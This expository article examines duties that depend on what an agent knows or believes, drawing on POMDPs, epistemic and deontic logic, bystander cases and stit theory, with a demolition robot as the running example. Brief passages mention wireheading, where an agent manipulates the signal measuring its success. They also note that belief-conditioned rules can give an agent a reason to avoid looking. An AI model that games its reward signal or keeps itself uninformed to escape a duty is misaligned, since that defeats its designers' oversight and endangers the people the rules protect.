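# Obligations That Depend on What an Agent Knows or Believes

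## Rules about the world and rules about what an agent knows

Most rules of conduct have a condition. In a world-state rule, the condition is a fact about the world. "Do not fire if there are people on the range" applies whenever people are there, whatever the person with the rifle thinks. In a belief-state rule, the condition concerns the agent's own information, as in "do not fire if you know, or think it likely, that there are people on the range." In daily life people often use the two wordings interchangeably, because they can usually see the thing the rule is about. But the two rules can require different things when the agent, whether a person, an organisation or a machine, sees only part of its surroundings. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all had to work out what an agent's duties are in that situation.

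Suppose a demolition robot arrives at a room. It gets 10 for demolishing the room and nothing for leaving it alone. There is a 0.1 probability that somebody is inside, and demolishing an occupied room does 100 of harm. The robot can look first, which carries a penalty of 1 and reveals whether anyone is inside.

The numbers come from the tiger problem, a well-known teaching example that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* to explain how a machine should act on incomplete evidence. Their agent stands before two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. It gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. The tiger harms the agent that opened the door, whereas the demolition robot harms other people and still gets its 10 unless its designer arranges otherwise.

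### Acting on incomplete observations

Before the robot looks, its observations do not determine which state the world is in. This is called partial observability, and the standard model of it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action turns one state into another, and the reward for each action in each state. It also specifies the observations the agent might make and the probability of each, given the action taken and the resulting state.

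An agent in a POMDP has no access to the true state, so it chooses its action using a belief state, the probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has observed and done. The demolition robot has only two states to tell apart, so its belief state can be given as one number, the 0.1 chance that the room is occupied. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that acting as if the most probable state were the true one is insufficient in general, because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. If the demolition robot acted only on the most probable state, an empty room, it would start work at once despite the 0.1 chance that someone is inside.

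When the agent does something and observes the result, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state. Write b for the old belief state, a for the action, o for the observation and s′ for a state the world may now be in. Then

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief and the action to give the probability of each new state before the observation. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the results add up to one again.

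Suppose the robot has only a microphone, which gives the right reading 85 percent of the time, the same accuracy as listening in the tiger problem. Listening doesn't move anyone, so the chances stay at 0.1 for "occupied" and 0.9 for "empty". If the microphone picks up voices, the weight on "occupied" is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 and the weight on "empty" is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. The total is 0.22, so the probability that the room is occupied is 0.085 / 0.22, or about 0.39. Even after hearing voices, the robot should think the room more likely empty than not, because occupied rooms were rare to begin with. If the microphone picks up nothing, the same calculation gives 0.015 / 0.78, or about 0.02. A clear look is the limiting case and sets the probability to 1 or 0.

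### Knowledge and obligation

Logicians often leave out the probabilities and consider only the situations that the agent's information leaves open. An agent knows a statement when it is true in all of them, and the usual symbol for this is K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who wants to feed her hens, but only if there is no dog in the yard. She cannot see the yard, but the hen clucks constantly and the dog never barks. What she hears fits a yard with a hen and no dog, and also a yard with both, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

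An agent can fail to know that there is a dog without knowing that there is no dog, as Zoe does. K also requires that a proposition be true in every situation left open, however improbable, so a robot that puts the chance of people in the room at 0.02 does not know that the room is empty. In POMDP terms, the situations left open are the belief support, the states with more than zero probability in the belief state.

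Knowledge in this sense is always true, since the actual situation is among those left open, but beliefs can be false. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) therefore uses a belief operator instead of K. Its agents have consistent beliefs and are aware of what they believe, but they can be wrong. For example, a robot that has mistaken the fourth floor for the seventh may believe that the room in front of it is empty when it is not.

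The other symbol is O, for "it ought to be that", from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the standard account, on which something is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable situations, permissible if it holds in at least one, and impermissible if it holds in none. On a common variant, the acceptable situations are the best ones according to some ranking. K and O therefore have the same structure. K means that something holds in every situation that might be the actual one for all the agent can tell, and O means that it holds in every acceptable situation.

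The logic of obligation and the logic of knowledge developed separately. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, trace the logic of obligation to Ernst Mally's work of 1926 and the logic of knowledge to Jaakko Hintikka's of 1962, and report that relatively few people had tried to combine them. About twenty years later, Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, still describes the systematic interaction between them as limited.

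### Four rules for the demolition robot

Let occ stand for "the room is occupied" and d for "the robot demolishes the room". Each rule below has the form "if this condition holds, then O¬d", that is, the robot ought not to demolish. (The "if" needs some care. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that the ordinary if-then of logic comes out true whenever its condition is false, which would make every conditional duty hold trivially in the situations it was never about. They write conditional norms as separate items and derive the duty only once the condition is met. Nothing more than that last step matters here.)

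The world-state rule is "if occ, then O¬d". Before the robot looks, this rule already either permits or forbids the demolition, depending on who is inside, but the robot can't tell which. Looking lets the robot find out, but doesn't change what the rule permits.

A knowledge-triggered prohibition puts K in front of the condition, as in "if K occ, then O¬d". A robot that has not looked does not know that anyone is inside, so it may demolish even if there is a family in the room. If it looks, the prohibition applies only if it finds people.

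A knowledge-conditioned permission reverses the default. The robot may demolish only if K¬occ, so if it does not know the room is empty, O¬d. A robot that has not looked must therefore leave the room standing, even when the room is empty. Demolition becomes permissible once the robot finds the room empty. In conversation, it would be easy to confuse "don't if you know there's someone in there" with "don't unless you know there isn't", but a robot that does not know whether the room is occupied may demolish under the first rule and not under the second.

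The last rule uses a probability threshold θ: if Pr(occ) > θ, then O¬d. Whether the robot may proceed before looking depends on the designer's choice of θ. If θ is 0.05, the robot may not proceed, because its probability of 0.1 exceeds the threshold, but if θ is 0.2, it may. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, build whole policies from such conditions. In their example, a robot on a spaceship has lost contact with the ship and does not know which of the two is broken. Its user wants it to try repairing itself if there is a "high" likelihood that the robot is at fault, and otherwise to try repairing the ship if there is a "high" likelihood that the ship is. Each "high" becomes a comparison between a probability and a threshold.

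The two rules about knowledge are the extremes of this last family. The knowledge-conditioned permission forbids demolition whenever Pr(occ) is above zero, and the knowledge-triggered prohibition forbids it only when Pr(occ) equals one.

After a clear look, all four rules forbid demolition if people are inside and permit it if no one is. Before the look they disagree, and they can go on disagreeing if the robot has only an imperfect instrument, such as its microphone. If the robot hears voices, the probability that people are inside rises to 0.39. The rule with a threshold of 0.2 then forbids demolition, but the knowledge-triggered prohibition still allows it, because a probability of 0.39 falls far short of knowledge. If the robot hears silence, the probability falls to 0.02, and the rule with a threshold of 0.05 permits demolition. The knowledge-conditioned permission does not, and with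 this microphone it never will, because any number of silent readings leaves some small chance that people are inside. A rule this cautious can therefore amount to a ban on demolition if the robot's instruments are never perfect.

### Why write a rule about belief at all

The robot's designer cares about people in rooms, and only the world-state rule refers to them. It is fair to ask why anyone would replace it with a rule about what goes on inside the machine.

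One reason is that an agent can base its actions only on the information it has. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the controller of a POMDP agent into two parts, an estimator that turns actions and observations into a belief state and a policy that turns the belief state into an action. The true state affects the policy's choice only through what the agent observes. If an occupied room and an empty one have so far produced the same observations, the robot's policy treats them alike, whatever rule its designer wrote. To follow "do not demolish if occupied" without fail, the robot would have to hold back until it knew the room was empty. Computer scientists have turned this step into a proof about programs.

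Someone therefore has to translate the rule about the world into terms the robot can use. Bramblett and Srivastava note that users typically state their preferences in terms of the full state, which the agent will not know. If the designer leaves the rule in that form, the robot has to decide how much risk of killing someone is acceptable. Writing a threshold into the rule returns that decision to the designer. Agents built on language models need the same translation. *Belief Memory* (2026), a proposal for how such agents should store what they have learned, criticises existing memory systems for recording noisy inferences as settled conclusions. An agent that stores "the room is empty" without recording how sure it was no longer has the number it needs to apply a threshold rule.

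The other reason concerns blame. Pacuit and colleagues describe a physician, Uma, whose neighbour is ill. She has no obligation to treat him until his daughter comes to the door and tells her, though he was just as ill before the visit. A strict world-state rule would have put Uma in breach of duty from the moment he fell sick, but few people would blame her for failing to treat an illness she had no way of suspecting. Similarly, a robot that checks a room with a good instrument, gets a false reading and demolishes the room has caused real harm and broken the world-state rule, but it is hard to name anything it should have done differently on the evidence it had.

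The world-state rule still matters because it measures whether things went well, and a robot can obey every belief-state rule in its program and still kill someone. Engesser and Ciabattoni use both standards. Their agent chooses the decision that least violates a set of weighted norms, and they distinguish the best choice given the agent's beliefs from the best choice given the facts. The two coincide under certain conditions, including a truthfulness requirement. Bramblett and Srivastava apply the standards to different things. Their rules of conduct query the belief state, while the goal, a working communication channel, is a fact about the world.

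### The agent's hand in its own information

Belief-state rules are difficult because their conditions are partly under the control of the agent they are supposed to bind. For example, whether a robot knows that someone is in a room depends on whether it looks, even though looking doesn't change whether anyone is there.

Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives an example of an action that changes only what an agent knows. A father must collect a birthday present from one of two post offices and does not know which. Suppose it is at the second. He tries the first, doesn't find it, and goes home. He is at home and the present is at the second office, just as before, but now he knows where it is. Most actions also change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between acting on the world and gathering information, because in general every action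 does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

The demolition robot can choose whether to listen through its microphone, but not what it will hear. It hears voices with probability 0.22 and silence with probability 0.78, and the average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those probabilities, is its initial belief of 0.1. Under the world-state rule, choosing whether to listen doesn't change the robot's duties. Under the knowledge-triggered prohibition, the robot has a duty to spare an occupied room only if it finds out that the room is occupied, which can give it a reason to leave the door shut.

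Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can seem to reward an agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards in the underlying states, and that a correct estimator prevents the agent from believing it is in a good state without grounds. Bramblett and Srivastava warn that rewards defined directly on belief states can lead to wireheading, in which an agent secures its reward by manipulating the signal that is supposed to measure success. Even with a perfect estimator, whether an agent satisfies a rule about its beliefs may not depend on the facts, because the agent can decline to look without making an error of inference.

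Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. Pacuit and colleagues compare Uma's case with others, including that of Mary, a hospital patient who is having a heart attack. Not knowing about the heart attack does not excuse the hospital, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. Uma has no such obligation to her neighbour, so a rule that mentions only what the agent knows does not distinguish the two cases.

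## Duties that arise when an agent learns something

Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Her duty to treat him begins when his daughter Ann tells her about the illness. Pacuit and colleagues wanted a logic in which Uma's duty can be deduced from what she learns. They also wanted to derive Ann's earlier duty to tell Uma.

Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, makes the same observation without formal logic. A man collapses on a train platform, and the only bystander does not know how to resuscitate him. She happens to take a first-aid course at work that day, and when another man collapses on the platform on her way home, she now has to help. In Carbonell's analysis, the reasons for helping were already nearly decisive, and knowledge was the last condition missing. Pacuit and colleagues build their definition in the same order, first settling which act would be best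 on the facts and then considering whether the agent knows it.

### Histories

A global history is a complete record of events in order, including events that nobody notices. Uma's case needs only four kinds of event: Sam vomits (v), Ann tells Uma about it (m), Uma treats Sam or offers to (r), and the clock ticks with nothing else happening (c). An agent's local history is the part of this record that the agent sees. Uma doesn't see Sam vomiting, so her local history has a clock tick in its place. If the global history so far is v, c, her local history is c, c. It would also be c, c if Sam had been well all along.

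Two global histories are indistinguishable for an agent if they give that agent the same local history. K then works as in the previous section, so Uma knows something if it is true in every global history she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

What Uma can infer depends on the protocol, which is the set of possible global histories. Pacuit and colleagues assume that Ann is truthful, so their protocol contains no history in which m occurs without an earlier v. When Ann speaks, Uma's local history becomes c, c, m, and every history that fits it contains v. Uma therefore knows that Sam has vomited, even though she did not see it. If the protocol also contained histories in which Ann lies, Uma could not tell from Ann's words whether Sam had vomited.

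### From the best act to a duty

Every complete history also has a value. Where the values come from is a job for an ethicist, the authors write, or perhaps a court, and only their ordering matters. Given what has happened so far, some continuations are the best. An act a is good, written G(a), if the agent does a in every one of those best continuations. G(a) depends on all the facts, including those the agent is unaware of. The agent has a knowledge-based obligation to do a if nobody else can perform that particular act and

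K G(a)

that is, the agent knows that a is good.

Acts have to be compared within one situation at a time. In the authors' example, some people are rich and some are poor, everybody is better off exercising, and it is better to be rich and lazy than poor and fit. Exercise should be compared with laziness for a rich person, and then separately for a poor one, because being lazy doesn't make anyone rich. Someone who instead compared the worst result of exercising with the best result of laziness would wrongly conclude that exercise might be a mistake.

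Uma likewise has to compare treating Sam with not treating him in two cases, one where he is ill and one where he is well. Treating him is better if he is ill, but leaving him alone is better if he is well, because a doctor who offers to treat a healthy man embarrasses herself. (The paper gives these outcomes different numbers in two passages, but the ordering within each case is the same.) Before Ann's visit, Uma's local history fits both cases. G(r) is true, because Sam is in fact ill, but K G(r) is false. After the visit, only the histories in which Sam is ill remain. Treating him is best in all of them, so Uma is obligated to treat him.

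Ann saw her father vomiting, so she knows that the best continuations are those in which Uma treats him. Uma will treat him only if she knows he is ill, and in this example she will know only if Ann tells her. Ann therefore tells Uma in every best continuation, which makes G(m) true. Ann knows this, so she ought to tell Uma. When she does, Uma acquires a duty to treat him.

These duties depend on Ann and Uma being able to trust each other. If Ann has good reason to think that Uma would not come even if she knew, then telling her achieves nothing, and on this definition Ann has no duty to tell her. If Uma has good reason to think that Ann always lies about her father's health, Ann's message gives Uma no duty either. Pacuit and colleagues exclude both possibilities by assuming what they call common knowledge of ethicality, which means that every agent's preferences match the shared values,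 everybody knows this, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

This is a strong assumption, and the authors concede that a hospital cannot take shared values for granted and has to use rewards and punishments to make its staff act as if they had them. The assumption also limits what the logic can handle. The authors build it in by leaving some histories out of the protocol, such as those in which Uma knows that Sam is ill and does nothing. The protocol then contains no history in which Uma knowingly fails her patient, so nobody can use it to work out what Ann should do if Uma refuses to come.

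### Why learning never cancels an absolute duty

K G(a) means that a is good in every history the agent has not ruled out, and learning rules out more histories. If a was good in all of them before, it is still good in all that remain. If it was good in only some, ruling out the others can make it good in all. Learning can therefore create a knowledge-based obligation but can never remove one. This property is called monotonicity, and it gives someone who would rather have no duties a reason not to learn. Pacuit and colleagues call knowledge-based obligations absolute because no information cancels them. Events that change the world can still end them. Uma's duty to treat Sam, for example, ends when she has treated him.

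Monotonicity raises a problem in a second medical case. Uma has a hospital patient whose condition responds to either of two drugs, d and d′, and d has the better record. She is about to inject d, unaware that this patient is allergic to it and should have d′. Rebecca, a nurse, knows this. Most people would say that Uma ought to give d until Rebecca tells her about the allergy, and d′ afterwards. But if learning never removes an absolute duty, Uma cannot have had an absolute duty to give d.

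In some of the histories that Uma has not ruled out, the patient is allergic and d is not the best drug. Under the definition, she therefore has no duty to give either drug until she has excluded every possible allergy. Doctors can rarely do this, so K is too demanding.

### Default duties

Pacuit and colleagues therefore define a weaker kind of duty. They arrange the histories in nested sets called spheres. The innermost sphere holds the most plausible histories, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones. An agent justifiably believes whatever is true in all the histories that fit what the agent has seen and lie in the smallest sphere containing any such history. The agent has a default obligation to do a when the agent justifiably believes that a is good, written B G(a). Anyone who has an absolute obligation also has the default one, but not the other way round.

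Patients usually don't have the allergy, so histories without it lie in the innermost sphere. Giving d is best in all of those histories that fit what Uma has seen, so she has a default obligation to give it. Once Rebecca speaks, no history in the innermost sphere fits what Uma has learned. Uma has to move out to a larger sphere, where the histories that fit are ones in which the patient is allergic and d′ is best. Her duty to give d therefore lapses, and a duty to give d′ replaces it. Rebecca's duty to speak arises much as Ann's did. She knows that Uma has a default obligation to give d and that d is the wrong drug.

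The authors accept that justified belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. They borrow a line from the short-story writer Damon Runyon, who said that backing the swift "is the way to bet," even though the race does not always go to them.

Default obligations ignore the stakes, which a gambler would also consider. The spheres rank histories by how plausible they are, regardless of how bad they would be. If the allergy is unusual, histories with the allergy lie outside the innermost sphere, so Uma has the same default obligation to give d whether the reaction would be a rash or death. Doctors who ask about allergies before they inject are responding to how bad a reaction could be, which this definition leaves out.

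### The Genovese case

Pacuit and colleagues also apply default obligation to the murder of Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York, in March 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched from their windows without calling the police. The authors explain this inaction without supposing that the neighbours were indifferent. Every neighbour knew that in the best continuations somebody called the police, but in some of those continuations the caller was somebody else. No neighbour therefore had even a default obligation to call, although as a group they ought to have acted. The authors quote a Mrs Koshkin, who told her husband not to phone because there must have been 30 calls already.

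Ignorance explains less here than it did in Uma's case. Treating Sam was already good before Ann's visit, though Uma didn't know it. But calling the police was not "good" in the technical sense for any of the neighbours, because a call from next door would have served equally well. If an act is a duty only when it belongs to every best continuation, nobody has a duty to do a job that several people could do equally well. Even a neighbour who knew everything about the attack, including that nobody had phoned yet, would therefore have had no duty to phone, which is hard to accept.

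The authors contrast the murder with a waiting room in which a child starts to cry while her mother is away. Nobody there has a default obligation to comfort her either, but everyone can see that no one is doing it, and typically somebody steps in. The authors attribute the difference to common knowledge. However, *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), an experimental paper, reports that the classic bystander effect, in which people help less when others could help instead, appeared when participants had common knowledge that help was needed. The participants were playing economic games, and the British Psychological Society notes the loss of realism in its account of the work. The experiments also do not quite reproduce the waiting room, where people can see that nobody has acted so far. Still, they make it doubtful that common knowledge of the need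 is enough.

The story of the 38 witnesses is wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked it against the trial record and other legal documents. Five residents of the overlooking apartments testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted at Moseley and scared him off, and the witnesses then saw Genovese get up and walk slowly round the corner. The second attack, which killed her, took place in a stairwell where only one known witness could have seen it. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, later swore that his father had phoned the police after the first attack. In 2016 the New York Times, which had started the story, wrote that its article had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived" and that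 two people did call the police (quoted by the blog The Daily Howler, 2016).

The corrected facts make the case more like Uma's. One trial witness saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. According to the Times, many thought they were hearing lovers or drunks quarrelling. These people did not know that anybody needed to make a call, so they did not reason that somebody else would. The argument of Pacuit and colleagues still applies to an imagined street of fully informed neighbours, and to Mrs Koshkin's remark, but it does not explain what most people in Kew Gardens did that night.

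The evidence on whether bystanders generally hold back is mixed. McGill University's *The Bystander Effect Started from a Lie* describes a laboratory study in which people overheard what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85 percent went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others had also heard it. The article also describes a study of CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. In nine out of ten conflicts, at least one bystander did something to help, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

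### Conditional duties and knowledge

Grossi, Kooi and colleagues (2021), in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, found another way to let new information cancel a duty. They work with states that describe both the agent's surroundings and what the agent does. They write a conditional duty as ⊙(φ | ψ), which they read as "if the agent knows ψ, then φ ought to be the case". The duty holds if φ is true in all the best states among those where ψ is true and which the agent cannot tell apart from the actual state. For a duty without a condition, ⊙(φ | ⊤), the test is the same but is not restricted to states where ψ is true.

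If the agent knows ψ, then ψ is true in every state it leaves open, so the best ψ-states simply are the best open states. A conditional duty then turns into an unconditional one:

(⊙(φ | ψ) ∧ Kψ) → ⊙(φ | ⊤)

Grossi and colleagues call this epistemic detachment. Uma has the duty "treat Sam if he is ill" all along, but she gets an unconditional duty to treat him only once she knows he is ill.

The ranking of states comes from a priority structure, a list of statements in order of importance. Uma's list has "Sam is not ill" at the top and "if Sam is ill, he gets treatment" below it. States in which he is well therefore rank first, followed by states in which he is ill and treated, then states in which he is ill and untreated. The list stays the same throughout the story, but the set of states changes, and Grossi and colleagues use action models to represent that change. An action model lists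 the events that may be taking place. For each event, it specifies what has to be true for the event to happen, what the event changes, and which other events each agent might mistake it for.

In one version, Ann shouts in the street that her father is ill. This can happen only if he is ill, so the update deletes every state in which he is well. Uma treats him in the best remaining states, so she now has an unconditional duty to treat him.

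Action models can also describe agents who learn different things from the same event. Chiyo and Fumio have to bet correctly on a coin hidden under a cup. Chiyo lifts the cup, looks, and uses sleight of hand to make sure the coin shows heads. Fumio sees her look and suspects she may have turned the coin over, but he can't tell. Chiyo now ought to bet on heads, but Fumio has no such duty and does not know that Chiyo has one.

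A duty can also lapse. Driss has promised to arrive at a party on time, and on the way he sees a car accident. Before the accident, the best open states were those in which there was no accident and he kept his promise. Afterward, every open state includes the accident, and the best are those in which he helps the people in the car, so he no longer has a duty to arrive on time.

The drawback of this flexibility is that it makes the theory somewhat optimistic. Grossi and colleagues look only at the best states the agent leaves open, while Pacuit and colleagues require an act to be best in every open state. Suppose the demolition robot's designer ranks demolishing an empty room above leaving any room standing, and demolishing an occupied room below everything else. Before the robot looks, the best state it leaves open is the one in which the room is empty and the robot demolishes it, so it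 has an unconditional duty to demolish. The duty reverses if the robot learns that somebody is inside, but until then the chance that it will kill someone has no effect on what it ought to do.

Grossi and colleagues use the same framework to distinguish several senses of "ought". In their example, a president knows that a world war has begun but doesn't know whether her country is involved. Her country is in fact involved, and the enemy has invaded it by land but not by sea.

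| Kind of duty | When it holds | What the president ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | φ is true in the best of all states, whatever anyone knows | Secure world peace, though she knows it is no longer possible |
| Absolute | φ is true in the best states she leaves open | Keep her country out of the war |
| Prima facie | Some true fact would give her an absolute duty if she learned it | Send the army, since she would have to if she learned of the land invasion |
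| All things considered | She would have an absolute duty if she learned all the relevant facts | Send the army but not the navy |
| Safe | No true fact she could learn would cancel it | Protect her civilians |

Pacuit and colleagues use "absolute" in a different sense. Their absolute duties hold whatever the agent learns, whereas the president loses her absolute duty to stay out of the war when she learns that her country is already in it. Her duty is also optimistic in the same way as the robot's duty to demolish, since she has it only because, for all she knows, the country is still at peace.

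Safe duties are closer to the older idea. A duty that φ is safe if φ is true in the actual state and if, whenever φ is true in an open state, it is also true in every open state that is at least as good. True information never removes the actual state, so the best states left after any announcement are at least as good as the actual one, and φ is true in them too. This proof depends on the requirement that φ already be true, which also means that nobody can ever breach a safe duty. A president who abandons her civilians, for example, has no safe duty to protect them.

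### Averaging over what the agent leaves open

Cignarale considers bad possibilities as well as good ones. His deontic action model logic assigns each state a desirability value and uses action models to determine which states the agent would still consider possible after each available act. The expected value of an act is the average desirability of those states. The agent ought to do α, under the assumption φ, if φ is true after the agent does α and no other available act has a higher expected value.

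Cignarale applies this to the allergy case, in which Alice gives the drug and her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. Drug d works almost every time unless the patient is allergic, in which case it never works. Drug d′ works 40 percent of the time either way. As far as Alice knows, d is worth either 100 or 0, which averages 50, and d′ is worth 40, so she ought to give d. Once she learns of the allergy, d is worth 0 and d′ is still worth 40, so she ought to give d′. Cignarale thus shows, without using spheres, how learning can cancel one duty and create another.

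The 50 comes from treating both possibilities as equally likely. Cignarale does this throughout and leaves probabilities to future work. If p is the chance of an allergy, d is worth 100 × (1 − p), which is more than 40 when p is below 0.6. Alice's duty to give d therefore holds at most realistic allergy rates, but if p were above 0.6, weighting the possibilities equally would lead her to give the wrong drug.

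Bethany's duty to speak is less straightforward. Before Alice chooses, Bethany considers it possible that Alice will give d, worth 0, or d′, worth 40. Telling Alice about the allergy does not change these possibilities, so speaking and staying silent have the same average value. The formula still distinguishes them, because Bethany ought to speak under the assumption that Alice will then know of the allergy and ought to give d′, and silence does not make that assumption true. Pacuit and colleagues derived Ann's duty more directly, by assuming that the doctor would act on what she heard.

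One of Cignarale's axioms also needs a correction. As printed, it says that an agent has a duty to do α under the assumption not-φ exactly when α is possible and the agent has no duty to do α under the assumption φ. If α is possible but is not the best act available, the agent has no duty to do α under any assumption, so the first half of the axiom is false and the second half is true. Adding "and α is the best act available" to the second half fixes this.

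### Agents who have learned nothing

In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, an agent without the relevant information has no duty. This is plausible for Uma, and somebody else's duty often fills the gap, as Ann's does. But the chain of duties has to start with someone who knows. If Sam lay unconscious and alone, nobody would have a duty to act, even though it would be best for Uma to treat him. Schwenkenbecher (2021) studies how ignorance in groups leads to inaction, and argues in *How We Fail to Know* that people have obligations concerning other people's knowledge as well as their own. Ann's duty to inform Uma is an example, but she has it only if she has already found out that Sam needs treatment.

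Carbonell accepts part of this result. She holds that people who know more owe more, but denies that this gives anyone an earlier duty to seek the training. On her view, the bystander on the platform did nothing wrong by not taking the first-aid course sooner. But a surgeon whose rare skill saves children may leave for another career only after meeting her immediate obligations, and then only if she finds a comparable replacement or moves to work that does about as much good.

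The demolition robot could find out whether the room is occupied by looking through a door, which takes far less time than a first-aid course or a surgeon's training. Yet Pacuit and colleagues' definition gives it no duty to look. If the room is empty, the best course is to demolish at once for a payoff of 10, because looking first would reduce the payoff to 9. If the room is occupied, the best course is to leave at once, because looking first would again lower the payoff by 1. Looking is not good in either case, so the robot cannot know that it is good. Even if the designer removed from the protocol every history in which the robot demolishes without looking, looking would be good only if the room was empty, and the robot doesn't know that it is.

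The default version is worse. If an occupied room is treated as the less plausible case, the robot justifiably believes that demolishing is best, and it has a default obligation to start work without looking. Ann ought to speak because she already knows what is wrong with her father, but the robot has nobody to tell it whether the room is occupied. G rates every act by what would be best if all the facts were known, and in that case there would be nothing to learn by looking.

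## What an agent ought to do when it cannot tell which act is best

Looking first seems sensible for the demolition robot, even though it is never the best act on the facts. The miners case in moral philosophy raises the same difficulty. Derek Parfit described it in an unpublished 1988 paper, and Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made it popular in 2010. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, A or B, and a rescue team doesn't know which. A river is about to flood the mine, and the team can block only one shaft. All ten miners will live if the team blocks their shaft and die if it blocks the other. If the team blocks neither, the water will spread over both shafts and kill one miner.

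Most people think that the team ought to block neither. It also seems true that if the miners are in A, the team ought to block A, and that if they are in B, it ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it follows that the team either ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the first judgement.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, reports that the most popular response to the miners puzzle has been to restrict reasoning by cases. Another response is to change the conditions to "if the team knows that the miners are in A" and "if the team knows that the miners are in B", neither of which is met. He proposes instead that "ought" has two senses here. The team objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in, but it has no subjective duty to do so because it doesn't know which shaft that is.

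One objection to this proposal comes from the way people talk. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, imagines a better-informed adviser who tells the team, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If the adviser and the team meant different things by "ought", the "no" would be out of place. Kolodny and MacFarlane, as Caso presents them, hold instead that any "ought" is relative to a body of information. But a designer writing down the duties must still choose which body of information to use, and the logics below are ways of doing that.

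### Choices and histories

These logics belong to stit theory, named after the phrase "sees to it that". They represent time as a tree of moments. Each moment has one past but may have several futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice rules out some histories but usually leaves several open, so each available choice is a set of histories. An agent α sees to it that φ, written [α]φ, if φ is true in every history in the set that α chooses. The agent then guarantees φ whatever the other agents do (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Without Action Types*).

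The philosopher John Horty added duties to this theory in 2001 by giving each history a value. One choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, all its histories are worth at least as much as all the other's. It dominates the other if the reverse does not also hold. A choice is optimal if no available choice dominates it. With finitely many choices, the rule for duties is then

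⊙φ holds for α if and only if every optimal choice of α guarantees φ.

Suppose Nikolai has 5 roubles and can stake them on a coin toss, which will leave him with 10 or with nothing. His best history is the one in which he bets and wins, so if his duties were whatever holds in the best history, he would have a duty to bet. Horty wanted to avoid this result. Under his rule, Nikolai has no such duty, because betting may turn out better or worse than keeping the 5 roubles, so neither choice dominates the other.

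### Three bets on a hidden coin

The bad result returns if Dolokhov has already put the coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and Nikolai can't see it. Nikolai can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. He gets 10 roubles for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one. Horty himself devised three puzzles of this kind, which differ in what Nikolai gets for declining.

Suppose a coin has been tossed, but the agent can't see how it landed. He gets 10 if he bets correctly, nothing if he bets incorrectly, and 5 if he doesn't bet. His only optimal choice is to bet on the side that the coin shows. He therefore ought to bet whether it shows heads or tails, and he knows this. Yet his prospects are the same as they were before the toss, so Horty's rule treats an open future differently from a settled fact that the agent can't see.

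If declining pays 10, Nikolai should decline, since he gets the full prize without risk. But if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is also optimal. On the view that he must do only what all optimal choices have in common, he therefore has no duty to decline.

If declining pays nothing, the only optimal choice is the winning bet. Nikolai therefore knows that he ought to win, but this doesn't help him choose a side.

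Duijf and colleagues separate two kinds of ability. Someone who draws a card from a face-down deck has the causal ability to draw the queen of diamonds, because one of the cards she could take is the queen. This is written ◇[α]φ, where ◇ means "it is possible that". She lacks the epistemic ability, because she doesn't know which card to take. Epistemic ability is written ◇K[α]φ, which here means that she could draw a card and know that it is the queen. It differs from K◇[α]φ, which is already true of her, since she knows that the queen is somewhere in the deck. Nikolai likewise has the causal ability to win but lacks the epistemic one.

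### Ranking kinds of acts

Working out what Nikolai ought to do requires comparing betting on heads with declining in each of the two situations he might be in. This is awkward in stit theory, because a choice is a set of histories running through one moment. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are therefore separate choices, and nothing in the theory marks them as the same kind of act.

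Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, added action types, which are kinds of act, such as betting on heads. Particular performances of a type are its tokens. If an agent cannot tell two moments apart, the same types must be available at both. Horty later used types to define an epistemic duty, which takes account of the agent's ignorance. He counts one type as at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out. The agent has an epistemic duty to see to it that φ if every optimal type results in φ at all those moments.

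In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) avoid the labels by changing what the agent is uncertain about. Nikolai cannot tell certain pairs of a moment and a history apart, whereas in Horty's models he cannot tell one moment from another. He can't distinguish betting on heads when the coin shows heads from betting on heads when it shows tails, but he can distinguish both from betting on tails. The relation itself therefore matches each choice with its counterparts at other moments, which they call its epistemic clusters.

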